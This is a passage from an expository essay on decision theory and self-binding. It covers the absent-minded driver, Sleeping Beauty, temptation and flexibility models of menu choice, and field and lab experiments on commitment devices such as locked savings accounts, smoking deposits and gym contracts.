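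The keyboard, however, gives him a new way to carry a decision from one exit to the next. The best plan he can make at the bar is now to type N a quarter of the time, which makes the trip worth 1.375, slightly more than 4/3. If he expects to follow this plan, then whenever he faces the question he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Y and N are then both worth about 1.67, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The conflict returns if he cannot randomise between the keys.

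### Passing on an order

An agent can also forget something without confusing two points on the same path. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's trees, an agent sees a chance event, acts, and then forgets what she saw. Suppose she sees how a fair coin lands. She can stop, which pays 2 after heads and 0 after tails, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to choose left or right. Left pays 3 after heads, right pays 3 after tails, and a wrong choice pays nothing.

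Her best plan, worth 2.5, is to stop after heads, but to go on after tails and choose right. Once she has seen heads, she would rather go on and choose left, which gives her 3. Battigalli asks how she could arrange this, since her later self cannot tell that she has departed from the plan and will choose right. If she goes on anyway, she gets nothing. Preventing that mistake would have been worth 1 to her at the start.

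Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent may be able to pass on an order even if she cannot pass on the reason for it. An officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery can still send word to fire. If the agent can leave herself the instruction "left", she gets 3 whichever way the coin lands, and her earlier self would be glad. Binding her is useful only if she would act as though she could pass the instruction to her later self when she could not.

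### Sleeping Beauty and her copies

Philosophers usually discuss this kind of forgetting through the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) treats it as closely related to the driver's problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing the day. If a fair coin came up heads, she never wakes again. If it came up tails, she drinks a potion that erases her memory of Monday and wakes once more on Tuesday. "Halfers" say that on waking she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

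Armstrong asks what Sleeping Beauty should do instead of what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin came up tails. On Sunday she knows that tails would mean two purchases. If she adds up the money from all her awakenings, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x, so she wants her later selves to buy at any price below 67p. If she averages over the awakenings in each outcome, she wants them to buy only below 50p.

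Armstrong uses a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency to get from Sunday's wish to Monday's action. Under this principle, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences.

| Earlier self | Later self | Can the earlier commit the later? |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty on Sunday | Beauty on Monday or Tuesday, with shared goals | yes |
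| Beauty on Monday | Beauty on Tuesday | no, Tuesday's Beauty has forgotten Monday |
| Beauty on Sunday | copies that each care only about themselves | the principle does not apply |
| driver at the bar | driver at either exit | yes, if he remembers the plan |
| driver at the first exit | driver at the second | no |

The exceptions make sense for commitments that the later copy has to carry out itself. An outside device would still work in those cases, just as the ropes held Ulysses after his preferences had changed. Money in escrow, which Armstrong lists among the ways to commit, could likewise influence a Beauty who had forgotten putting it there.

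In a variant with no Sunday, an incubator creates one or two copies depending on the coin, so nobody exists beforehand to commit them. Armstrong argues that copies with shared goals should still pay the same prices, because how a problem came about should not affect the decision. His anthropic decision theory extends this to agents that are not identical. They look for an assumption about how their decisions are linked, such as "we will both decide the same way", that comes true if they all accept it. They then maximise expected utility using the coin's ordinary odds.

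Whether Beauty needs to bind her later selves on Sunday depends on how they reason. A causal reasoner counts only the effects of her present purchase, while an evidential reasoner also counts the purchase her other self will presumably make. The table assumes that Beauty adds up the money.

| Beauty on waking | Highest price she will pay | Value of binding her on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| causal thirder | 67p | nothing |
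| evidential halfer | 67p | nothing |
| causal halfer | 50p | 10p if the coupon costs 60p |
| evidential thirder | 80p | 12.5p if the coupon costs 75p |

Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that causal thirders always maximise the payoff expected in advance when payoffs add up across awakenings, while causal halfers sometimes do not. He does not think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the driver who sticks to 2/3 in Aumann and colleagues' calculation is also a causal thirder. They add that their version of causal reasoning works badly for agents that cannot randomise.

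### What forgetting gives the driver a reason to buy

Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, although they call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But a driver who remembers that plan, can randomise, and reasons as Aumann and colleagues recommend will carry it out without being bound to it. Forgetting by itself therefore gives him no reason to bind himself. He does have a reason if his later self will choose by a rule that conflicts with the plan, or will be unable to carry it out, because he would then face a real loss.

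In every version, the driver does not know where he is. A reliable mark made on the dashboard after he passes the first exit would let him continue at the first exit and leave at the second, a policy he cannot follow without it. He would get home every time, and the value of the trip would rise from 4/3 to 4, so at the bar the mark is worth up to 8/3 to him. It would not restrict his later self. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids from their model.

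## Agents that care which options stay open: temptation and flexibility

A dieter who will order salad whatever else is on the menu may still prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. The proof that binding has no value doesn't apply to this dieter, because it assumes that an agent values a menu only by its best option. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped that assumption. In their theory, an option the agent will never choose can make the agent worse off by tempting it, so an agent with consistent preferences and a perfect memory may have a reason to bind itself.

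### Ranking menus

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the agent chooses a menu at the first date and picks an item from it at the second. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, list four axioms that Gul and Pesendorfer impose on the ranking of menus at the first date. Three are the familiar order, continuity and independence axioms, applied to menus. For independence, a mixture of two menus contains every lottery, with fixed odds, between an item of one and an item of the other. The fourth axiom, set betweenness, is new. It requires that if M ≽ N, then M ≽ M ∪ N ≽ N, where M ∪ N is the menu that combines M and N.

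An agent that cares only about the best item satisfies a stronger condition than set betweenness, which allows extra options to make a menu worse. If the agent ranks M at least as high as N, it is indifferent between M and M ∪ N, because M already contains the best item.

In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) justify the axiom by supposing that only the most tempting item on a menu affects the agent. Suppose M is the better menu. Temptations never help, so M ∪ N is no better than M. It is also at least as good as N. If the most tempting item in M ∪ N comes from M, adding N to M does no harm. If it comes from N, an agent with menu N already faces it, and adding M only gives that agent more to choose from.

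An agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when it ranks menus by a formula with two expected-utility functions, u and v:

```
V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)]  −  max v(y)
       x in M                y in M
```

The function u ranks single-item menus, since v cancels out when there is only one item. The function v measures how tempting each item is. At the second date the agent picks the item x with the highest u + v, and the menu is worth u(x) minus the amount by which v(x) falls short of the highest v on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this shortfall as the utility the agent loses by exercising self-control.

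Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 1 and v = 3.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value | What the agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | salad |
| Salad and burger | 5 | 3 | 2 | salad |
| Burger only | 4 | 3 | 1 | burger |

The agent eats the salad whether or not the burger is there, yet it would give up as much as 3 to have the burger removed. A more tempting burger lowers the menu's value further, until the burger's v reaches 4. Above that, the agent eats the burger, and the menu is worth 1, the same as the burger alone. Making the burger less appetising raises the menu's value, to 4 if v = 1, even though the agent was never going to eat the burger. For the agents in the earlier proof, making an option worse could never help.

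The formula by itself describes only how the agent ranks menus. Bénabou and Pycia point out that Gul and Pesendorfer need further assumptions to read it as an account of temptation. One is that the agent would rank menus at the second date just as it did at the first, which makes the agent time-consistent. Unlike Ulysses, who begs the crew to untie him once he hears the song, this dieter would still be glad to have the burger taken away when it is on the table.

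### Temptation at every date

Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, add temptation to the decision problems of Kreps and Porteus and let them run on with no last date. They call the resulting preferences dynamic self-control preferences. Only immediate consumption c is tempting, and M′ is the menu the agent will face tomorrow:

```
W(M) = max E[u(c) + v(c) + δW(M′)]  −  max E[v(c)]
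```

Both maxima are taken over the lotteries in M. The agent works backwards, as a Kreps–Porteus agent does, and its preferences are recursive and time-consistent. If v is constant, it cancels, leaving discounted expected utility. Otherwise, the agent strictly prefers to remove any option that would raise its self-control cost or that it would choose despite ranking another option higher by u. Gul and Pesendorfer find that, in an economy of such agents, removing a nonbinding constraint changes prices and allocations.

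Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, models a saver who is tempted to spend everything at once. The saver's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and its self-control cost is λ times the utility it passes up by not spending all its wealth today. Each period it saves a share δ/(1 + λ(1 − δ)) of its wealth, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the share is 90% if λ is 0, about 82% if λ is 1, and 60% if λ is 5. A bank that released only the sum the saver had planned to spend each period would remove the self-control cost, and the saver would save 90%.

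Temptation can also explain the reversals that theorists usually attribute to hyperbolic discounting. An agent that must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday is not tempted on Monday, because it can have neither payment immediately. On Tuesday it can have the 16 immediately. Without any change in its preferences, the agent may take the 16 then, and may have been willing on Monday to pay to rule it out.

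Gul and Pesendorfer show that in finite problems without chance, their self-control model can reproduce the behaviour of Strotz's sophisticated planner if v is multiplied by a large enough number, because the agent then gives in to every temptation. In the restaurant example, any factor above 4/3 is large enough. When there is no last date, the game between Strotz's selves may have many equilibria, but the self-control model still gives each problem a single value.

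### Deleting the temptation

Such an agent also has a motive to modify itself. If a potion made v constant, nothing would tempt the agent, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 5. The agent would gain 3, the same as it would from removing the burger.

For every menu, the potion is at least as good as binding. For any item x, u(x) + v(x) minus the highest v on the menu is at most u(x), so no menu is worth more than the highest u on it. If the agent binds itself to a smaller menu N, it gets at most the highest u in N. With the potion, it gets the highest u in the original menu, which is at least as high. The potion also works on menus the agent did not foresee. If the kitchen has run out of salad, an agent that removed burgers from its menu goes hungry, but one that has lost the craving can eat the burger and get 1.

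In the earlier proof, changing tomorrow's preferences had no value because the altered self could only pick something the unaltered self could have picked. Here the altered self picks the same salad as the unaltered self, but the agent still gains because the potion removes the disutility of resisting temptation. A potion that made v agree with u would work equally well.

The result depends on u including everything the agent values about its food. In the formula, a burger on its own is worth 1 however tempting it is, so the pleasure of giving in adds nothing beyond what u already includes. If a person's craving is part of why she enjoys burgers, removing the craving with the potion might also lower u, and she would then lose something by taking it.

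### One agent or two

Critics have asked whether Gul and Pesendorfer have replaced changing preferences or only described them differently. Bénabou and Pycia obtain the same values for menus by modelling a conflict within the agent. A short-sighted Doer cares only about v, and a Planner cares about u + v. Both exert effort, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In the restaurant, the Doer gains 3 if the burger wins and the Planner gains 1 if the salad wins, so the Doer exerts three times as much effort and wins with probability ¾. The menu's expected value under u is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2, the same as before.

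On this reading, the conflict now occurs within one date rather than between two. The equality holds only because Bénabou and Pycia leave the effort of the struggle out of the agent's welfare at the first date. The agent dislikes having the burger available only because it may eat the burger.

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, model temptation without an inner struggle. Their later self chooses whatever maximises v + A × u, where A is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The salad scores 5A and the burger scores 3 + A, so the later self chooses the salad only when A is above 3/4. The earlier self again expects a u of 2. Dekel and Lipman prove that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a model of this kind.

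The two accounts violate different assumptions in the proof that binding has no value. With self-control costs, the agent does not value a menu by its best element. With random indulgence, the later self does not share the earlier self's preferences. The ranking of menus therefore can't show which assumption has failed, or whether the agent is time-consistent.

Both dieters would pay up to 3 to have the burger removed, but what they later eat can distinguish them. If the burger stays, the one with self-control costs eats the salad every time, and the indulgent one eats the burger on three visits out of four. Dekel and Lipman also compare agents that make the same choices from menus and agree on u. The agent with self-control costs always wants to bind itself at least as much as the indulgent one does, and if anything tempts it, its desire to do so is stronger for at least one menu. Someone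 who never gives in but still pays to avoid temptation fits the self-control account, provided she predicts her own behaviour correctly. If she wrongly expects to give in, she might pay for that reason instead.

Financial choices may provide another test. Gul and Pesendorfer cite Narayana Kocherlakota's argument that time-inconsistent investors would hold either only assets that are easy to sell or only assets that are hard to sell. Agents with self-control costs can hold both, which is closer to what people do.

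Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, propose a related model with two kinds of self to explain apparent time inconsistency and other anomalies. In Dean's presentation, a patient long-run self can give up some utility to change what a series of short-run selves want, each of which lives for one period. The basic version is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, so describing the agent as two selves does not by itself lead to different predictions.

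The predictions differ if resisting temptation becomes disproportionately harder as the temptation grows. In *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, Noor (2010) describes a person who picks salad over a burger but switches to the burger when a large burger is added to the menu. For example, suppose the large burger has u = −1 and v = 5, and the self-control needed to choose an item reduces utility by a quarter of the square of the gap between the highest v on the menu and that item's v.

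| Menu | Salad | Burger | Large burger | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and burger | 5 − 2.25 = 2.75 | 1 | – | salad |
| All three | 5 − 6.25 = −1.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 | burger |

An agent that follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula could not do this, because it always picks the highest u + v, and the large burger does not change those sums for the other two dishes. In *An Approximate Dual-Self Model and Paradoxes of Choice under Risk*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) find the same division in choices between gambles. When the cost of self-control is proportional to the utility forgone, the ranking of gambles doesn't depend on the menu and satisfies independence. When the cost rises faster than that, the ranking depends on the menu and can produce Allais's pattern.

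Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that the two-self model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions when the short-run self cares only about the current period. Even adding periods in which nobody acts can matter too much. They show that this sensitivity goes away if the short-run self cares at least somewhat about the future.

### When the menu itself tempts

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent ranks menus before feeling any temptation. Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, doubts that an observer can assume such a moment exists. A dieter choosing a restaurant may already be drawn to one because it serves burgers. If the attraction is strong enough, she will refuse to bind herself by choosing a restaurant without them, and an observer who takes her ranking of menus at face value will conclude that burgers don't tempt her.

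Noor points to treatments for alcohol and heroin addiction that work by making relapse unrewarding. These treatments have limited success, mainly because patients stop taking the medication even though they say they want to be treated. An agent tempted only by immediate consumption would have no reason to avoid such a treatment.

In Noor's model, the agent discounts the considered value of a future menu by δ per period and its tempting pull by a smaller factor, γ. So when it chooses a menu t days ahead, it ranks menus by V(M) plus (γ/δ)^t times the highest v on the menu. The table uses γ/δ = 2/3 and compares the burger from the earlier example with one that has v = 8, which the agent would eat if it could.

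| When the agent picks the restaurant | Salad only | Both, burger's v = 3 | Both, burger's v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in advance | 5 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Two days before | 5 | 3.33 | 4.56 |
| The day before | 5 | 4 | 6.33 |

The moderately tempted agent chooses the salad restaurant at every date. The strongly tempted agent would choose it two days ahead, but by the day before it wants the burgers. Judged far in advance, the strongly tempted agent gains 4 from binding itself and the moderately tempted agent gains 3, yet the strongly tempted agent refuses to bind itself if the chance comes late. It is not time-consistent, and it has to bind itself before the restaurant that serves burgers becomes tempting.

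Noor proposes inferring what agents think they should do from their choices between distant options, when temptation is weak. In his model this gives the same answer as Gul and Pesendorfer's ranking of menus before temptation. He notes that the method relies on stable circumstances. If someone expects her tastes to change for reasons other than temptation, her distant choices will reflect those expectations too.

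Noor's objection also matters for public policy. Gul and Pesendorfer keep the usual assumption that people's choices show what makes them better off. If their model implied that smokers should want a higher cigarette tax, but smokers voted against it, Gul and Pesendorfer would count the vote as evidence against the model. On Noor's account, a smoker may vote against a tax he thinks he should have, because the prospect of cheap cigarettes tempts him in the voting booth.

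### Wanting a larger menu

An agent that doesn't know what it will want has the opposite concern. In 1979 Kreps studied agents that may prefer a menu of two items to either item alone. He showed that they act as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the best it offers to each:

```
V(M) = sum over tastes s of  max U(s, d)
                             d in M
```

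Suppose an agent will wake up tomorrow wanting either tea or coffee, with equal chances.

| Menu | If it wakes wanting tea | If it wakes wanting coffee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coffee only | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The agent would pay up to 1 to have tea added to a menu that offers only coffee. It prefers the menu with both drinks to either drink alone, which violates set betweenness. It would never pay to have a drink removed, because removing one never improves the best available option under any of its tastes.

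The agent values flexibility because it accepts each of its possible future tastes as the right judge of the outcome. Suppose instead that it wants tea today and judges tomorrow's drink by today's taste, so that tea is worth 3 and coffee 1 whatever it wants tomorrow. The odds of each future taste are unchanged, so its later self will choose coffee from a menu of both half the time, and that menu is worth only 2. Tea alone is worth 3, so the agent would give up as much as 1 to have the coffee removed.

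A potion that settled tomorrow's taste would be no more attractive to the flexible agent than a restriction. If the potion guaranteed that the agent would choose coffee, and the agent judged that result by the tastes it would otherwise have had, the menu's value would be 2.5. The agent would give up as much as 1 in value to avoid drinking the potion.

Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, find Kreps's theory incomplete because it does not connect the list of tastes to what the agent later chooses, and cannot rule out an agent that likes long menus whatever is on them. They start instead from the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus and drop the requirement that the agent can compare every pair. Such an agent acts like a committee of expected-utility maximisers. It definitely ranks one lottery above another only when all the members agree,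 but must still choose when they disagree.

They also require time consistency, which means the agent should not later choose something it was willing to give up earlier. Suppose all the members rank both tea and coffee above cold soup but disagree about which drink is better. The agent would let someone take the soup off tomorrow's menu but would want to keep both drinks. Tomorrow it may choose either drink without contradicting today's ranking, but choosing the soup would be inconsistent.

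Kraus and Sagi prove that each member of today's committee values a menu by the best items it offers tomorrow's members, and values it more as those items improve. The agent therefore likes flexibility and may want to put off a choice. It doesn't need to assign probabilities to its future tastes. If it can compare every pair of options, the model reduces to ordinary recursive utility, in which keeping unchosen options has no value.

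Kraus and Sagi also conclude that time consistency rules out a strict preference for binding, which Gul and Pesendorfer's time-consistent agent has. The two results are compatible because they rest on different conditions. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent ranks menus the same way at both dates, but its welfare depends on the menu as well as on what it picks. In Kraus and Sagi's model, a menu matters only for what the agent might later choose from it. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula subtracts the value that the taste v gives to its favorite item on the menu, so adding an item that v ranks higher can lower the menu's value, whereas Kraus and Sagi's weights on future tastes are almost everywhere positive.

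## Experiments on people who can bind themselves

An agent that meets every condition of the proof never pays to restrict its later options. A person who does pay therefore either breaks one of the conditions or has made a mistake, but we can't tell which from the payment alone.

| Why someone might buy a restriction | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| She expects her later self to choose badly by her present lights | her later self shares her present preferences |
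| She expects to resist an option but finds resisting it unpleasant | she values a menu only by its best item |
| She wants an excuse to refuse relatives who ask for money | nobody else responds to what she is able to do |
| She misjudges what the restriction will do for her | none; she has made a mistake |

Accepting a free restriction is even weaker evidence of time inconsistency, since a time-consistent person may be indifferent to it. Refusing one does not prove consistency, because naive people refuse too, and sophisticated people may want flexibility in an emergency.

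The proof establishes only what follows if an agent meets its conditions, so experiments of this kind cannot refute it. They can show which conditions people fail to meet, and how often.

### A savings account with a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer clients a savings account that barred withdrawals, except in emergencies, until the client reached a date or sum of their choosing. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it was an ordinary account with some options removed. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one.

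A month earlier, a survey had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos today and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27% were more impatient about the first choice than the second, as hyperbolic discounters would be. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. For men the difference was 4.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Another 20% of clients were more patient about the first choice than the second, but this did not predict whether they opened an account.

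After a year, clients offered a locked account had added 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings than a control group, a large gain on average balances of about 500 pesos. A third group had received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. Compared with that group, the gain was 288 pesos and not statistically significant, although clients offered a locked account were 6 percentage points more likely to have raised their savings by over a fifth. Half of the locked accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit. But when 110 accounts reached their chosen date, clients left the money in all but one of them. They may have valued the lock, or they may just not have got round to closing the account.

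A lock also keeps savings away from other people. A woman with consistent preferences might want one so that she can truthfully tell her husband or parents that the money is out of reach, much as Schelling's house buyer wanted a bet that would bind him. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that married women wanted the account more than single women did, and in most households in the region the wife already holds the money. They could not rule out the motive, though, because most single women there live with their extended families.

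### Reversals on paper and reversals in practice

Each participant answered all the survey questions on one day, so the survey tested stationarity, not time consistency. Ashraf and colleagues recognise that someone whose discount rate depends on the calendar date could give the same answers and have no use for a locked account. They treat the link between preference reversals and opening an account as evidence against this explanation, but the link is weak.

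Halevy, who separated the two properties, measured how often they come apart. According to the supplement to Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015), subjects worked down a list of choices between $100 immediately and some other sum in a week. At least half of the subjects were time-consistent across dates, and three-quarters of those were also stationary. If exactly half were consistent, the subjects would divide roughly like this:

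| | Stationary | Not stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Not time-consistent | 25% | 25% |

A researcher who questioned these people on a single day would suspect everyone in the right-hand column of being time-inconsistent. A third of the people suspected would be time-consistent, and the researcher would miss half of those who were inconsistent.

Money makes the test harder to interpret. Someone who can borrow and lend will discount money at the interest rate, whatever her tastes, and someone short of cash this week may take the $100 for that reason alone. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) avoided the problem by having subjects allocate real work between dates and comparing their choices over time. A companion study used money. In the paper's published version, subjects showed very little inconsistency about money but considerably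 more present bias about work, meaning they gave extra weight to avoiding effort now. Those with more present bias about work were also more likely to want a device that would bind them. This is better evidence than the savings survey that people bind themselves because they expect to change their minds, since the experimenters observed the changes of mind.

Even these measurements may depend on how experimenters carry out subjects' choices. In a typical design, subjects choose in advance and again when the work is due, and a random draw decides which choice counts, so a decision to put off work today might not take effect. Reddinger (2025), in an unpublished paper, had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If that result holds up, earlier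 experiments have underestimated present bias. It would also mean that delay and risk are less separate as sources of reversal than they appear in theory, since the preference for certainty is also why people take the sure 3,000 in Allais's example.

A person may also abandon a plan because she was wrong about the future. Suppose she agrees to do most of the work next week, when she expects to be less busy, and then finds that she is just as busy as before. Her plan fails even though her preferences have not changed. An experiment by Gibson and co-authors distinguishes such optimism from present bias by how people respond to information about their own past choices. The results refute the hypothesis that present bias is the only source of inconsistency, and they are consistent with optimism. This might explain why few people take up offers to bind themselves, since an optimist sees no need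 to. Telling her how her earlier plans turned out may help her more than a commitment device would.

### Deposits against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract aimed at a person's own temptation rather than at her relatives. The same Philippine bank offered smokers an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months, then asked them to take a urine test for nicotine. Smokers who passed got their money back. If they failed or did not turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

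The experiment involved 2,000 smokers, of whom 781 received the offer and 83 (11%) signed. Signers were more likely to have told the interviewer that they wanted to stop smoking and expected to succeed. They were also more likely to say that they already avoided situations that made them want to smoke (66% against 51% of those who declined), as one would expect of sophisticated agents. This last difference was less clear after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. By the end, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, or a fifth of a month's income.

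About two-thirds of the clients failed the test and lost their deposits. Some may have been naive about how strong a penalty they needed. Those who failed had deposited 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. But a smoker who understands herself perfectly could also accept a high risk of losing the money for a better chance of quitting, and Giné and colleagues leave both explanations open.

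In a savings experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own instalment plan and their own penalty for missing it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. One explanation is that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Such a penalty is worse than none, because people act as they would have without it and then have to pay.

In a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what one assumes about people who were never tested. Their pass rate was more than a third higher than the control group's. However, the figures from the largest wave of the experiment do not fit well with the explanation that the contract worked by binding the people who signed it.

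| Group in the largest wave | Passed after a year, among those tested |
|---|---|
| Signed the contract | 24% |
| Received the offer and declined | 18% |
| Control group | 14% |

Only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract in that wave signed it. Most of the gap between the offer group and the control group therefore came from people who had turned the contract down and so were not bound by it. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more desirable or more feasible. Chance could also account for much of the pattern, because the numbers are so small.

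### Contracts for more exercise and for less

An experimenter can't tell whether a person took a restriction by mistake or for good reason without also offering her a restriction that makes no sense for her. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, did this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option never pays more than the first. A time-consistent member who wanted to go 12 times could take the certain $80 and go, so the conditional offer only adds a penalty for falling short.

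Members faced the same choice for targets of 8 and 16 visits. Take-up was 64% for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Being randomly given the 12-visit contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits over the four weeks. Economists have often read results like these as evidence that many people know they are time-inconsistent and benefit from binding themselves.

But the researchers also offered members $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the target, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

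Someone might sensibly want to make at least 8 visits and fewer than 16, but taking both contracts with the same target is much harder to explain. A member who needs help reaching 12 visits expects to go less than she would like, and one who needs help staying below 12 expects to go more than she would like. If everyone took contracts only for self-control, members who took the contract for reaching a target should have been less likely to take the one for staying below it. Carrera and colleagues found that they were more likely to take it, at every target.

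Random errors in judging the contracts would produce this pattern, because people who make larger errors are more likely to accept a bad offer of either kind. The researchers checked whether members had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the results. People also took contracts when they were not sure they would meet the condition. Social pressure to accept is another possible explanation. These results don't show that exactly half of the demand was mistaken, since some people who took both contracts may have had a real use for one of them, and some who took only one may have taken it in error.

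The experiment included a second measure of whether people want to change their own future behaviour. Suppose a member expects to visit 8 times, and someone offers to raise her payment per visit by 10 cents. If she is time-consistent, the offer is worth about 80 cents to her. The raise might also lead her to make an extra visit, but she was almost indifferent about that visit, so it adds almost nothing to the offer's value. If she would pay $1 for the raise, she must also value being motivated to visit more often. By this measure, members on average valued each additional visit by their later selves at between $1.78 and $3.00.

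On average, people in the study saw a conflict with their later selves, but this measure did not predict who took the contracts. When the researchers told some members about their past attendance and warned them that people at this gym overestimate how often they will go, those members put a higher value on being pushed to attend but took fewer contracts. Greater self-knowledge could explain both results if it shows a member that she needs help and also that she will probably miss the target and lose the $80.

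Carrera and colleagues fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model to the data. On average, members multiplied the value of anything delayed by β = 0.55 but believed that their later selves would use 0.84, so they recognised only about a third of their present bias. The model implies that contracts to go more often left the people who took them worse off, by an average of $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Many missed their targets. Others put off going, then crowded in visits late in the month to avoid the penalty. These estimates apply to one kind of contract at one gym, and a contract with a gentler penalty might do better.

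Demand for restrictions is therefore a poor measure of time inconsistency. Errors and pressure can raise it, while naivety and the value of flexibility can lower it. The work experiment still provides evidence that demand for binding follows measured present bias. But given the gym results, a high take-up rate by itself, such as the 28% for the savings account, is weak evidence of how many people have inconsistent preferences.

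### Removing a temptation one would resist

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a dieter may want burgers off the menu even though she would order salad anyway. In Dekel and Lipman's theory, a dieter who gives in at random can rank the menus the same way. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter therefore has to observe what people choose when burgers stay on the menu.

In the laboratory experiment in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (Toussaert 2018), subjects had to do a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story while they worked. They first ranked menus that did or did not give access to the story. A random mechanism then decided which menu each person got, so some who had preferred to have the story removed had to work with it available.

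Between a quarter and a third of the subjects ranked the menus as people with self-control costs would. Virtually all of these subjects resisted the story when they faced it, as they had expected to. Toussaert concludes that policies restricting tempting options could bring larger benefits than models of present bias predict, because those models include no gain for people who would have resisted.

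This is the clearest experimental case of people who want a restriction without expecting to change their minds. They later did what they had wanted to do, so inconsistency cannot explain why they preferred the shorter menu. They also predicted their behavior accurately, so they probably weren't exaggerating the risk of giving in. Dekel and Lipman's account, in which people give in at random, fits poorly too, because someone should then have given in. However, a story is a mild temptation, and the same people might well give in to cigarettes.

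Some people may also bind themselves to feel more motivated to pursue an option, without particularly expecting their willpower to fail. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required more effort or a longer wait. They often did, and those who committed more in the effort task also tended to commit more in the waiting task, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The researchers compared a computational model in which people commit because they expect their willpower to fail with one in which they commit to maximize their motivation to pursue the larger reward. The second model fitted the choices better.

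### Who keeps to a plan under risk

Experiments with decision trees test the plans of people who violate expected utility. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) studied the common-ratio effect, in which people's choices in two problems posed by Allais conflict with expected utility. They divided the step from one problem to the other into four principles to find where people depart from expected utility.

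An experiment with real money found a violation of timing independence, a principle that most theories of dynamic choice accept. In the Allais tree, the principle requires a person to make the same choice whether she decides before the first draw or after surviving it. This kind of violation gives a sophisticated agent a reason to bind herself. Unlike earlier work, the experiment did not presuppose any of the principles it tested. This matters because experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one at random, which gives honest answers only if people treat each question separately.

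*When Allais meets Ulysses* gives the same subjects several versions of the problem to test each one for violations of time consistency, consequentialism and reduction. It finds that the level of the probabilities plays an important part in violations of reduction. The common-ratio effect, the pattern underlying Allais preferences, is also less stable than textbooks suggest. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) reexamined 39 articles with 14,909 observations and found that the effect depends systematically on how experimenters design and run the test. The number of people with Allais preferences in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many would need to bind themselves in another.

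People who do have such preferences may be naive, sophisticated or resolute, and their choices alone do not always show which they are. The disappointment-averse agent from the Allais tree shows why an experimenter also needs to know how much a person values the tree before it starts.

| Type | Value of the tree before the draw | Choice after surviving the draw | Would pay to bind herself |
|---|---|---|---|
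| Naive | 444 | takes the money | nothing |
| Sophisticated | 429 | takes the money | up to 16 |
| Resolute | 444 | gambles | nothing |

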